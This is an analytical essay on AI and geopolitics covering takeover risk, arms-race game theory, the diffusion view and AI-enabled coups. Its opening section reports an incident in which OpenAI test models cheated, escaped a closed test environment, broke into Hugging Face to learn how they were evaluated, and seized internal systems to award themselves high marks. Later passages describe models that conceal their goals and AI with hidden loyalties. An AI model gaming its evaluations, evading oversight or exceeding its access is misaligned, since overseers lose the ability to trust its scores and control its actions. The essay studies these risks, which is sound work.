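His argument starts with training, where developers reward models for high scores and some models learn to get them by cheating. When developers penalise the cheating they find, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A much more capable system trained this way might come to treat people as the main obstacle to a high score. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) gives his outline of what could follow. Even if it started with no ambition to rule, such a system might take over one company, spread across the internet,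 absorb other companies and recruit human allies, with each gain making the next one easier.

Christiano's main example is an incident in July 2026. By his account, OpenAI was testing new models in a closed environment when the models found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks, and that the evaluators would penalise any cheating they noticed. The models got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they had effectively taken control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high marks.

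So being a leading developer did not protect OpenAI from losing control of its own systems for days, even though no outsider had attacked it and nobody had told the models to rebel. But the incident is not evidence that AI systems already want to rule. Christiano says the models did not see humans as obstacles to overcome or have the ambition to take over completely, as they would in a takeover attempt. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he describes the harm from this and similar events as "very small-scale", but he worries about what the same failure would lead to with the AI systems of 2028. That is an extrapolation, since taking over a test cluster is far easier than overpowering a government, and developers now have a warning.

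Christiano has no formula for the risk and calls any number a subjective opinion. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He hopes it will be much lower, because he does not expect them to go that fast. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These figures don't measure quite the same thing as the 50% estimate, but together they suggest that he blames haste for much of the danger.

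Outsiders cannot check some of the evidence he relies on. He told the Toronto audience that three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data. He said they had reached a conclusion similar to his about how fast AI research might accelerate, but could not publish their results.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic than Christiano about an intelligence recursion started at full speed. They think losing control would be "highly likely and the default". They think a government might start one anyway, because officials who thought they were about to lose a race for superintelligence might accept a chance of disaster above 10%. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

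### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman link the two dangers because they think the assumptions behind a race also make it dangerous. For the winner to get a decisive military advantage, AI must improve so suddenly that rivals cannot catch up in time, and it must also overcome their nuclear deterrents. If the improvement were gradual, rivals would keep pace, or see the outcome coming and intervene. But a sudden leap leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army in the world.

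Secrecy would not make the race safe. If Chinese spies can get into an American project, China can copy the results and the lead shrinks. If they can't, China has fewer ways to keep up and more reason to attack. Tight security would probably also mean concentrating the project in a few places, which would be easier to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they find fault with all of them:

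- Its rivals might not have understood what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide how far it had got. This would be very hard, given the electricity, buildings and researchers involved.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning not to risk an attack. The race would then be so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

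Supporters of this view also cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war with the leader. This is weak evidence, because people playing a game risk nothing by attacking.

Their alternative is for both countries to hold back. They compare the choice to a trust dilemma, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks the other will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, about 11%. With these payoffs, inspections could be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to hold back.

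Most of the argument depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. The payoff is low because Katzke and Futerman expect a state that races alone to face war, loss of control or the collapse of its own democracy. The argument would not deter a government that thought it could avoid all three, because that government might value winning at 20 and would then race whatever the other side did.

Even a government that believes in the danger might race if it distrusts its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead.

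Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that inspections could provide the missing trust, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from most civilian AI work. The second reason is less convincing, since companies already train their most capable general-purpose models to sell them, and a state could do much of the work towards superintelligence while calling it commercial development. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread the training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

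### Whether the leader could promise restraint

A leader that could not get a treaty might still try to reassure its rivals on its own. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it easily could. Aschenbrenner's offer not to interfere in his rivals' affairs is such a promise. In a later article, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states cannot trust each other not to use superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks has not considered whether a state could deliberately earn that trust.

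Words alone would do little, since an aggressive state would say the same things as a peaceful one. The usual remedy is a costly signal, a sacrifice large enough to reveal what a state intends or to change what it has reason to do later. But spending money up front fails here, because an aggressive leader would spend it too. It plans to dominate everyone afterwards, so it has even more to gain than a peaceful leader from avoiding a preventive attack.

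A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its promise could work. In Patell and Guest's model, if dominance is worth V to an aggressive leader and the penalty for breaking the promise is m, the promise holds only if m is at least as large as V. If dominance is worth 100 and the damage to the country's reputation amounts to a penalty of 20, the leader will break its promise. Giving Congress more say over first strikes would raise the penalty somewhat, as would writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American AI models should behave.

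Changes in power and intentions weaken any such promise. A penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously richer, and other states would have few ways to punish a country that no longer needed them. The people who made the promise may also leave office, or may think differently about dominance once it is within reach. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, but this only helps while those officials stay in office and don't change their minds.

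A stronger option, called a foreclosure guarantee, would make it very hard or impossible for the leader to abuse its power. For example, the United States might build AI systems that could not design new superweapons or refused to. But developers do not know how to make a model refuse reliably, and a company that could not keep its models inside a test environment is in a poor position to guarantee what their successors will do. Rivals would also have to be sure that the United States had no other, secret systems. Ordinary scientific research by AI could lead to new weapons too, and a restricted AI might help build an unrestricted one.

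One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips, as a kind of hostage, in a country it does not control. It would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to strike two targets at once. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything so drastic today.

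A promise might not have to be fully convincing, though, because the rival is also unsure whether the leader will gain a decisive advantage. In the bargaining example, the rival attacked only if it saw more than a one-in-three chance of being dominated. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, and an 80% chance that the leader would then use it. The combined chance is 48%, so the rival attacks. If signs of restraint lower the second figure to 50%, the combined chance falls to 30% and the rival does not attack. But if the leader's AI then improves and the first figure rises to 70%, the combined chance is 35%, and the rival attacks even though nobody's intentions have changed.

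## The view that AI spreads too widely for one winner

A rival that expects to have similar AI soon has little reason to attack the leading AI project. People who hold the diffusion view expect rivals to catch up quickly. They compare AI to electricity, which no country managed to keep for itself and which brought large gains only after factories had changed how they worked. They make two independent claims: that other countries soon get whatever the leader has, and that the leader itself needs many years to turn a new technology into wealth or power.

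### Who gained from earlier technologies

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding defends the second claim in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the older account, a country rises by dominating a few new industries, such as cotton or chemicals, and collecting the profits before others catch up. According to George Washington University's Elliott School, where he teaches, Ding instead asks why some states did better than others at adopting new technologies on a large scale.

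Ding's answer starts from general-purpose technologies, the few inventions, such as electricity or the computer, that nearly every industry can use and that keep improving as they spread. Because they have so many uses, most of the gain goes to the industries that adopt them rather than the industry that makes them. Adoption takes decades because each industry has to work out its own uses, and it requires people who understand both the technology and the industry. Ding concludes that the country that gains most is the one with the broadest supply of competent engineers, even if it has few of the best scientists and did not make the original invention. He calls the schools, professional societies and technical standards that support this supply "skill infrastructure".

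One of his test cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. If dominating new industries were what mattered, Germany should have overtaken Britain instead. An English chemist, William Perkin, made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1914 German companies made most of the world's dyes. Germany also had strong electrical companies and better scientists than the United States. Yet in 1914 Germans were still poorer on average than the British, while Americans had become richer than both.

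Ding traces the American rise to machine tools, which cut metal accurately enough to make interchangeable parts. American gunmakers used them early, the makers of sewing machines, bicycles and farm machinery followed, and mechanics carried the methods from one industry to the next. British engineers had invented many of these tools, but the Americans had more people who could put them to use. This was partly because states founded colleges with federal land grants after 1862, and partly because engineers' societies agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws. Britain still trained most of its engineers on the job, and German technical colleges concentrated more on theory. Ding doesn't think electricity can explain the American rise, because American factories gained most from it in the 1920s, which was too late.

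The United States also had an enormous home market, plenty of raw materials, and wages high enough to make machines worth buying, so it is hard to say how much credit its engineers deserve.

Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) concludes that no single country can monopolise AI, and that governments should worry less about having the most advanced AI and more about training engineers and helping the whole economy adopt it. Ding thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to do this, though he admits that forecasts about technology are speculative.

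A country can still come out ahead, as Britain and then the United States did, but their advantage came slowly and fell well short of rule. In 1914 the United States had the world's largest economy and a small army, and the other great powers did not take orders from it. If other countries have decades to respond to a lead in AI, the leader might become very rich without ever being able to dominate them.

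### Why control of a model is not control of the world

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they expect AI to transform the economy. They expect this to take decades because inventing new methods, building applications and adopting those applications happen at different speeds. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

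Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates this with lawyers. A new version of a language model is an invention, and a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation. Diffusion happens only when law firms generally adopt the tool. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations and laws. His example is the electrification of factories. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

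Each stage has its own delays, and a better model removes only some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm in failing to modernise. The obstacle is a slow institution, which better software would not fix.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling a model is very different from controlling the world. AI has effects when somebody deploys it, and many people can refuse, regulate or delay its use in a hospital, bank or army. Many of the limits on an AI system's power are therefore outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor add that these limits *should* be outside it. Their view is partly advice, and their forecast will be less accurate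 if governments and companies ignore that advice and quickly give AI systems wide powers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will outthink people as completely as Amodei imagines when he compares a country without advanced AI to mice at war with humans. They think few real tasks are like chess, which computers win easily because it rewards enormous amounts of calculation. Much of the error in election forecasts, for example, comes from missing data and chance, so they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than a trained team with simple software.

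Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI forecast *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had no reason to make people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had misunderstood them. They count a person's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI also makes human teams better. This is a good answer as long as both sides have similar tools. If one country's AI were several years older than the leader's, its teams would have worse tools, and counting those tools as part of their ability would not help them much. So this argument also needs the other half of the diffusion view, that rivals catch up.

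### What they concede about attacks

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI really is normal. He accepted that AI had so far affected jobs slowly, but he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because AI models can develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not expect. He thought these risks justified extraordinary measures, including laws to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

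Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about jobs relies on slow adoption but their argument about attacks can't, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. They said the argument about attacks depends instead on whether a new ability helps defenders as much as attackers, and on how well society has prepared.

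This concession matters a great deal because the quickest route to dominance that Aschenbrenner describes is superhuman hacking that shuts down other countries' armed forces, and a government could do that without waiting for its hospitals and law firms to adopt AI. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon give one country a far larger economy, but it gives much less protection against a sudden attack. The intended victims would be better protected by having comparable AI, so that they could find and repair the same weaknesses first.

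Kapoor and Narayanan think other states can match the best AI models within months because the core methods are well known. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium, a material that is hard to do without. But AI also has a physical bottleneck in advanced chips. Kapoor and Narayanan call American controls on chip exports a modest measure and doubt that they can keep dangerous abilities from spreading, whereas Amodei expects the controls to determine who has the most advanced AI. The disagreement is partly about which systems matter. A copied or open model may be enough to do harm, but a rival may still be unable to buy enough chips to train and run the best one.

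In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They seem overconfident, given that OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident doesn't weaken their argument about the economy, which they say readers can accept separately.

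### Several contests instead of one race

There is a similar disagreement in American foreign policy. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan called "Winning the AI Race". In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues that there is no single race to win. Countries compete to build the best models, to control chips and data centres, to spread their own technology and standards abroad, and to put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another.

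Kahl thinks the United States leads in models, though by less than it once seemed, and that its largest advantage is in compute. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. But he finds the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal for drafting, translation or routine programming. China might therefore win more customers abroad with cheaper systems that are nearly as good, and it might also do better at building AI into machines. He expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different areas.

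Even on Kahl's account, AI spreads partly because governments let it. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, the company's second most powerful, to approved Chinese customers, and Kahl thinks the decision makes a divided world more likely. People who hold the dominance view would also say that some of the contests matter more than others. If a good enough model with enough chips could design better robots and cheaper products, the leader in models and compute could later win the other contests.

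*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes up this disagreement directly. It argues that every confident strategy depends on assumptions that its supporters have not tested, and turns the main ones into three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a long time? Can rivals easily copy a breakthrough? And is China racing for the frontier, or planning to imitate what others build and sell it cheaply? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. The first two questions do most of the work:

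| | Rivals struggle to catch up | Rivals catch up easily |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | A lead that could last, and that nobody contests if China is not racing | A brief lead, then superintelligence in several countries |
| Progress levels off | A long contest in research and industry | A contest over whose systems the world uses |

The diffusion view belongs on the right-hand side of the table, and Narayanan and Kapoor's version falls mostly in the bottom right corner. The top right corner, where superintelligence arrives but is copied quickly, is much more dangerous. Fast copying limits the advantage the winner can keep, but a country that let a rival reach superintelligence first would still be vulnerable until it caught up, even if that happened quickly. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends that the United States keep racing in that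 world, mainly to defend itself.

Catching up can also be easy in one part of AI and hard in another. A rival might steal or imitate a model within weeks and still need years to match the data centres, energy supply and skilled people behind it. The rival could then have last year's best AI cheaply, while the country with more hardware ran many more copies and trained the next model first.

The London institute Chatham House looks beyond the two leading powers. In a 2026 paper, it argues that the AI market may become multipolar, so that one or two countries would find it harder to dominate. It bases this on four trends:

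- Governments are spending heavily on defence AI, which helps companies in places such as the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine. Silicon Valley itself grew out of military contracts.
- Large AI companies are working more closely with their own governments and armies, which makes foreign customers uneasy about depending on them.
- Many governments want their own AI and supply chains, even if these cost more or work less well.
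- Investors doubt that spending on the frontier will pay off. The large American technology companies spent more than $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, and a fall in the market could move attention to cheaper open models.

In this account, too, the race has several parts: reaching the frontier, spreading AI through the economy and finding uses for it. China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two. Chatham House calls its conclusions speculative and says that the United States and China remain firmly ahead at the frontier. Its paper is about markets and does not consider how useful AI is in battle. A country could have a thriving AI industry and still be unable to defend itself against a much better system. And a country that builds its own models on imported American chips depends on another country for chips instead of models.

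### A technology that does research and replaces workers

An obvious weakness of the comparison with electricity is that AI may invent better AI and take over thinking from people, while electric motors did neither.

If AI did its own research, the resulting intelligence explosion would mainly cast doubt on the claim that rivals catch up, because copying last month's model helps little if the leader's AI has already replaced it with a much better one. A chip shortage might not hold the leader back for long either. Amadori and colleagues report that supporters of the dominance doctrine think AI could help design and produce faster, more efficient chips.

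The second difference, that AI might replace workers, could undermine Ding's mechanism. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed their brains, and it is not clear what they would move to if machines replaced brains as well. For Ding, a country succeeds because it has many engineers who can fit a new technology to each industry. If AI could do that work, the leader's supply of engineers would depend on how many chips it had, and its schools and professional societies would matter less. But AI engineers could also help the countries behind it. A poor country that could rent good ones by the hour might adopt new technology faster than any country did in the past, if the AI's owner was willing to rent them out.

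*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more generally that AI may change things gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike anything before it. That is correct, and it limits what the first few years of adoption figures can prove.

The usual reply is that research is only part of the work. Suppose that AI speeds up a share s of a project by a factor of k and leaves the rest alone. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

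1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k).

Suppose a new missile defence takes ten years: four for research and design, and six for building factories, field tests and training soldiers. If AI does the research and design 100 times faster, the project still takes just over six years, a total speed-up of about 1.7 times. But if robots and better simulations let AI do nine of the ten years' work 100 times faster, the project takes about thirteen months. The reply therefore depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up, which nobody yet knows for AI much better than today's.

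Narayanan and Kapoor say that building and deploying powerful systems runs into outside limits that better designs cannot remove. AI research might also have slow parts of its own. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI models will become central to their own development, but that repetition and waste will grow as developers add more AI agents and compute, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive. It still expects changes large enough to destabilise society within a few years. A steady pace would not by itself bring a rival closer to the leader if the rival had fewer chips and improved more slowly.

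Adoption figures, many of them old, support the claim that AI's use lags behind its abilities. Narayanan's slides put generative AI use at 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The 2025 guide reports that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried them on a given day. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included dictation software. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

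Delays in adoption can also end quickly, as they did with "thinking" models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose the right kind of model automatically, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's account the use of "thinking" models rose dramatically. The millions of users did not have to learn anything or reorganise their work. Adoption may speed up elsewhere too if AI agents can take over whole jobs, because an employer could then give an agent the same instructions and accounts as a new employee, without redesigning the office around it. Hospitals, courts and armies would probably still be slower, since they would need permission to use even capable agents.

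As of May 2026, AI had not visibly transformed the American economy as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan note that Thompson found average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. National averages can hide losses in particular groups, such as people looking for their first job. They are also a poor measure of military power, because a government could become dangerously good at hacking without any visible change in growth or employment.

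Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that a new model, good or bad, should change anyone's mind about their view, because they are predicting how fast society adapts, whatever the models can do. This makes the view hard to refute with test scores. But in a footnote to the guide, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. When they wrote that, in September 2025, they thought researchers were nowhere close to such AI. In May 2026, with three colleagues, they criticised Google for claiming that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, since the prompt ran to thousands of lines and Google had not released the code. They still acknowledged mounting evidence that AI agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

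## The view that a small group could take power with AI

Even if every great power had equally good AI, a few people inside one of them could still use it against their own country. People who hold this view think so because rulers have always been limited by their need for others to carry out their orders, and AI may remove that limit.

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. They formally commanded one of the world's largest armed forces, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers would not storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were holding out. If the group had commanded AI soldiers programmed to obey the defence minister, those soldiers would have stormed it.

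### The people a ruler needs

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, makes the general argument in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026). Political power is a monopoly on legitimate force, which has always required soldiers, police officers and a large bureaucracy, all funded by taxes on what people earned or produced. Rulers needed so many people to fight, administer and pay taxes that they had to bargain with them. Ball thinks AI could end each of these needs. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, software could do the work of officials, and a government could fund itself from the output of data centres instead of taxing wages. People might keep voting but have little or no influence.

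A small calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plot needs n people, and each of them independently refuses or reports it with probability q. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)^n.

If q is 5%, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of getting through. One that needs 20 has a 36% chance, and one that needs only five has a 77% chance.

People don't decide independently, though. A soldier who expects everyone else to obey will probably obey too, which is how small groups of officers have taken over countries. Stalin always had enough soldiers and clerks to carry out his orders. The need for cooperation has therefore been a weak check on power in many places, and a strong one mainly where people expect each other to refuse. Established democracies would lose the most if that need disappeared.

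According to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile of the problem for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Anyone who wanted to rule everyone would have to overcome this wide spread of power as well as the reluctance of their own staff.

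### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how a small group could use AI to seize power. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. The three writers worry most about people who already have authority: heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI developers. Their account involves AI that does not exist yet. This AI would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and companies could run millions or even billions of copies of it.

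The first danger is AI that is openly loyal to whoever holds an office. Such loyalty could arise without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's examples, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because it fears a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when they conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. A head of state has a respectable reason to ask for such obedience, since in many countries the head of state formally commands the armed forces.

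The second danger is hidden loyalty. An AI system could appear to serve an army or a ministry while serving somebody else. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. But Forethought describes today's deception as basic and easy to find, and it takes a lot of skilled work to produce. That could change once AI does most AI research. The head of an AI company could then have an obedient AI workforce make the next generation of systems loyal to him, without involving any employee who might object. Each generation could build the same loyalty into the next, and the army might end up using some of these systems.

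The third danger is that a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Developers already use their models internally for months before releasing them. This matters little when progress is slow, but during an intelligence explosion a few months' lead could create an enormous gap, just as it could between countries. Executives might restrict the best hacking or weapons-design systems for good safety reasons but exempt themselves. They could then use those systems to plan, build weapons in secret, or break into military systems that others had deployed.

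A fictional example in the report combines all three dangers. The American government puts all its frontier AI work into one project and gives the director wide authority. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it build hidden loyalties into later systems, which the army buys. When he and the president fall out, his robots surround the White House. The takeover depends on several decisions that a government could make differently. In the story, the government gives one man control of the only frontier project, so nobody else has the skill to inspect his work and the army has no other supplier.

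According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so the plotters would not need to automate a whole army. But they would need some machines that could fight people and hold buildings, and these have developed more slowly than software. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production might bring this below $1. The robots in that estimate cannot yet do most of what a soldier does.

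Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, doubts that anyone will have exclusive access for long, because competition between AI companies makes a monopoly less likely and open-weight models reduce the risk further. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous than several, but thinks a serious risk remains even with several equally capable companies, because officials could push for obedient AI in the army. Open models do not stop a president from buying such systems and arming them.

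### Countermeasures

Forethought matches its proposals to the three dangers, although several of them help with more than one.

| Danger | Who could exploit it most easily | What makes it possible | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to an office-holder | Heads of state and military officials | An institution replaces people with AI that obeys one person | AI must follow the law; the army buys from several suppliers; no one person directs enough military AI for a coup |
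| Hidden loyalty | Leaders of AI developers | AI does most AI research, and auditors have weaker AI than the developer | Independent audits of models, training data and code; security measures that also bind senior executives |
| Exclusive access | Company heads and senior officials | One developer is far ahead, or keeps its best systems for a few people | Several independent bodies get access; developers disclose what their systems can do and how they use their compute |

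Forethought also wants governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. This conflicts with the tight security that Aschenbrenner wants, which would probably put a few people in charge of the work.

Splitting military contracts among several suppliers helps prevent a coup only if the other systems intervene when one supplier's robots attempt it. If those robots seize the capital and the rest stay in their barracks waiting for orders, the coup may succeed with a third of the force. The robots would therefore have to recognise a coup and refuse to help, or even resist it. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. Forethought wants fully autonomous systems to make their own judgements and to refuse some orders, even when a commander insists they are legal.

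Commanders will dislike AI that can refuse their orders, and they have good reasons. In a constitutional crisis, the courts may disagree about who is the lawful president. An AI that refuses orders too readily could lose a war, and one that can overrule its commander is harder to correct if its judgement is bad. A narrow rule would reduce these risks. A robot might obey most disputed orders but refuse to surround a parliament or arrest judges, much as soldiers are expected to do now. The rule would be hard to apply if a leader took power through a series of small steps that each looked legal.

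Someone powerful enough to attempt a coup might also be powerful enough to abolish the safeguards against one. Forethought concedes this but thinks some safeguards, such as government oversight and technical limits built into contracts, are hard for one person to remove. It adds that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. This seems right about opportunists, and safeguards that a leader has to dismantle in public would at least warn others. They would do less to stop a popular president who had spent years filling the courts and the army with supporters.

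Ball takes his title from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers", limits written into a constitution, could hold back people who wanted power. The American founders relied instead on giving rival institutions enough power to resist each other. Hadshar suggests something similar for AI. She wants several branches of government to have the best AI systems, along with better AI tools for understanding what is going on in the world, according to Qureshi's summary of her interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. A legislature whose AI was two years behind the president's would find it hard to tell whether the army's systems had a hidden loyalty.

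### Whether the plotters would stay in charge

Anyone who used AI to take power might end up handing that power to the AI. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* argues that as AI becomes more intelligent and autonomous, it will act less like a tool that gives people power and will increasingly "absorb power" itself. If so, a coup would be a step toward people losing control of AI, and the plotters would be the first to be harmed.

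Forethought answers that the danger of a coup exists whether or not developers learn to control their AI. If they do learn, they can make it loyal to a few people. If they fail and know it, a plotter is less likely to rely on the AI. If the AI only seems to be under control, a plotter might trust it and take over the country with its help, and it might then remove him. Forethought thinks coups of this kind could succeed for a time.

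This answer shows that the plotters' eventual failure would not protect anyone else, because the courts and the army would already have lost their power to resist. But it does not show that a small group would end up ruling. A coup is also a bad time to find out whether AI is trustworthy, because the plotters would have to work quickly and in secret, probably without the outside testers who might notice a problem.

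Some people think the difference between rule by a few humans and rule by AI hardly matters. Hadshar lists their arguments in the footnotes to *New 80k problem profile*, a post about her article. The first is that most takeovers would involve both humans and AI seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time which was happening. The second is that either way, most of what could be good about the future would be lost. The second argument goes too far, because a human dictator needs food and air, might want other people around, and might be persuaded or die. But the first is a good reason to favour countermeasures that work in both cases. For example, an auditor checking an AI for loyalty to a chief executive could use many of the same methods to find goals that nobody intended.

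### Concentration without a plot

Power could also move to a few people without anyone planning it. In the interview, 80,000 Hours describes a United States in which elections continue and people are getting rich. Voters choose whichever candidate offers the most material benefits, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else hears and believes. Nobody in this scenario has broken the constitution, so soldiers and judges would have no clear moment to refuse.

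*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, explains why governments might let this happen. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people. A government funded by workers' taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, but one funded by oil can get by without them. If AI did most of the work, the same could become true in every rich country, and companies and governments would have less reason to invest in people whose labour they no longer needed.

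The comparison also suggests a way out. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and became one of the richest and most equal countries in the world, because it was already a stable democracy whose voters could decide how to use the money. Institutions that exist before the windfall seem to matter a great deal. But oil replaced only part of the state's income, so Norway still needed its people as teachers, nurses, engineers, soldiers and taxpayers. AI might replace most of what people do.

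*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that people could lose power without any AI rebelling or any human plotting to seize it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, soldiers, voters and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, they come under less pressure to serve people, and the effects can reinforce one another. For example, a company that earns more by automating can spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws may make it easier to automate.

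This differs from Hadshar's story in who ends up in control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think even the people nominally in charge may lose influence, because a minister or chief executive who overrules the AI too often will lose to a competitor who does not. If they are right, there might be no ruler at all, and a leader in AI could win every contest and still find very little left for a human to decide.

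Gradual concentration of power would be harder to resist if AI advanced quickly. Tom Davidson, interviewed in ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, thinks democratic institutions may struggle to govern change at the pace of an intelligence explosion. If a parliament took three years to pass a law, the law would be designed for an earlier generation of the technology. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters will have more time to notice that power is becoming concentrated and to tax the gains while they still have political power.

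The weakest step in the gradual story is from being unnecessary to being powerless. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies try hard to please them because they vote. For votes to stop mattering, someone has to stop counting them honestly, ignore the result, or control what voters believe. The first two look much like a coup, which people can recognise and oppose. The third differs from a coup, and it depends on how persuasive AI becomes and whether voters have access to AI from more than one source.

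### Why such rule might last

Dictators have always had to keep some people happy. According to *Behavioural Geopolitics*, an investment strategist's newsletter, an autocrat typically depends on a couple of dozen helpers who run the army, the treasury, the police and the courts. He must pay them, which leaves less money for schools and hospitals. If he spends more on the public instead, a rival can win the helpers over by promising them a larger share. The autocrat's dependence on these helpers leads to both corruption and coups.

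A ruler with loyal AI could stop paying supporters. Forethought thinks the new rulers might replace even their closest allies, including those who helped with the coup. Strikes would have little effect if machines did the work, and if machines also replaced human troops, there would be no soldiers to side with protesters.

AI would also help with surveillance, which has always needed many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and many more informants, in a country of 16 million. AI could listen to every telephone call and read every message without any of them. However, surveillance did not save the East German government. It knew about the protests in Leipzig that October, but when about 70,000 people marched, the security forces let them pass. So surveillance probably matters less than having people or machines that will act on what it finds.

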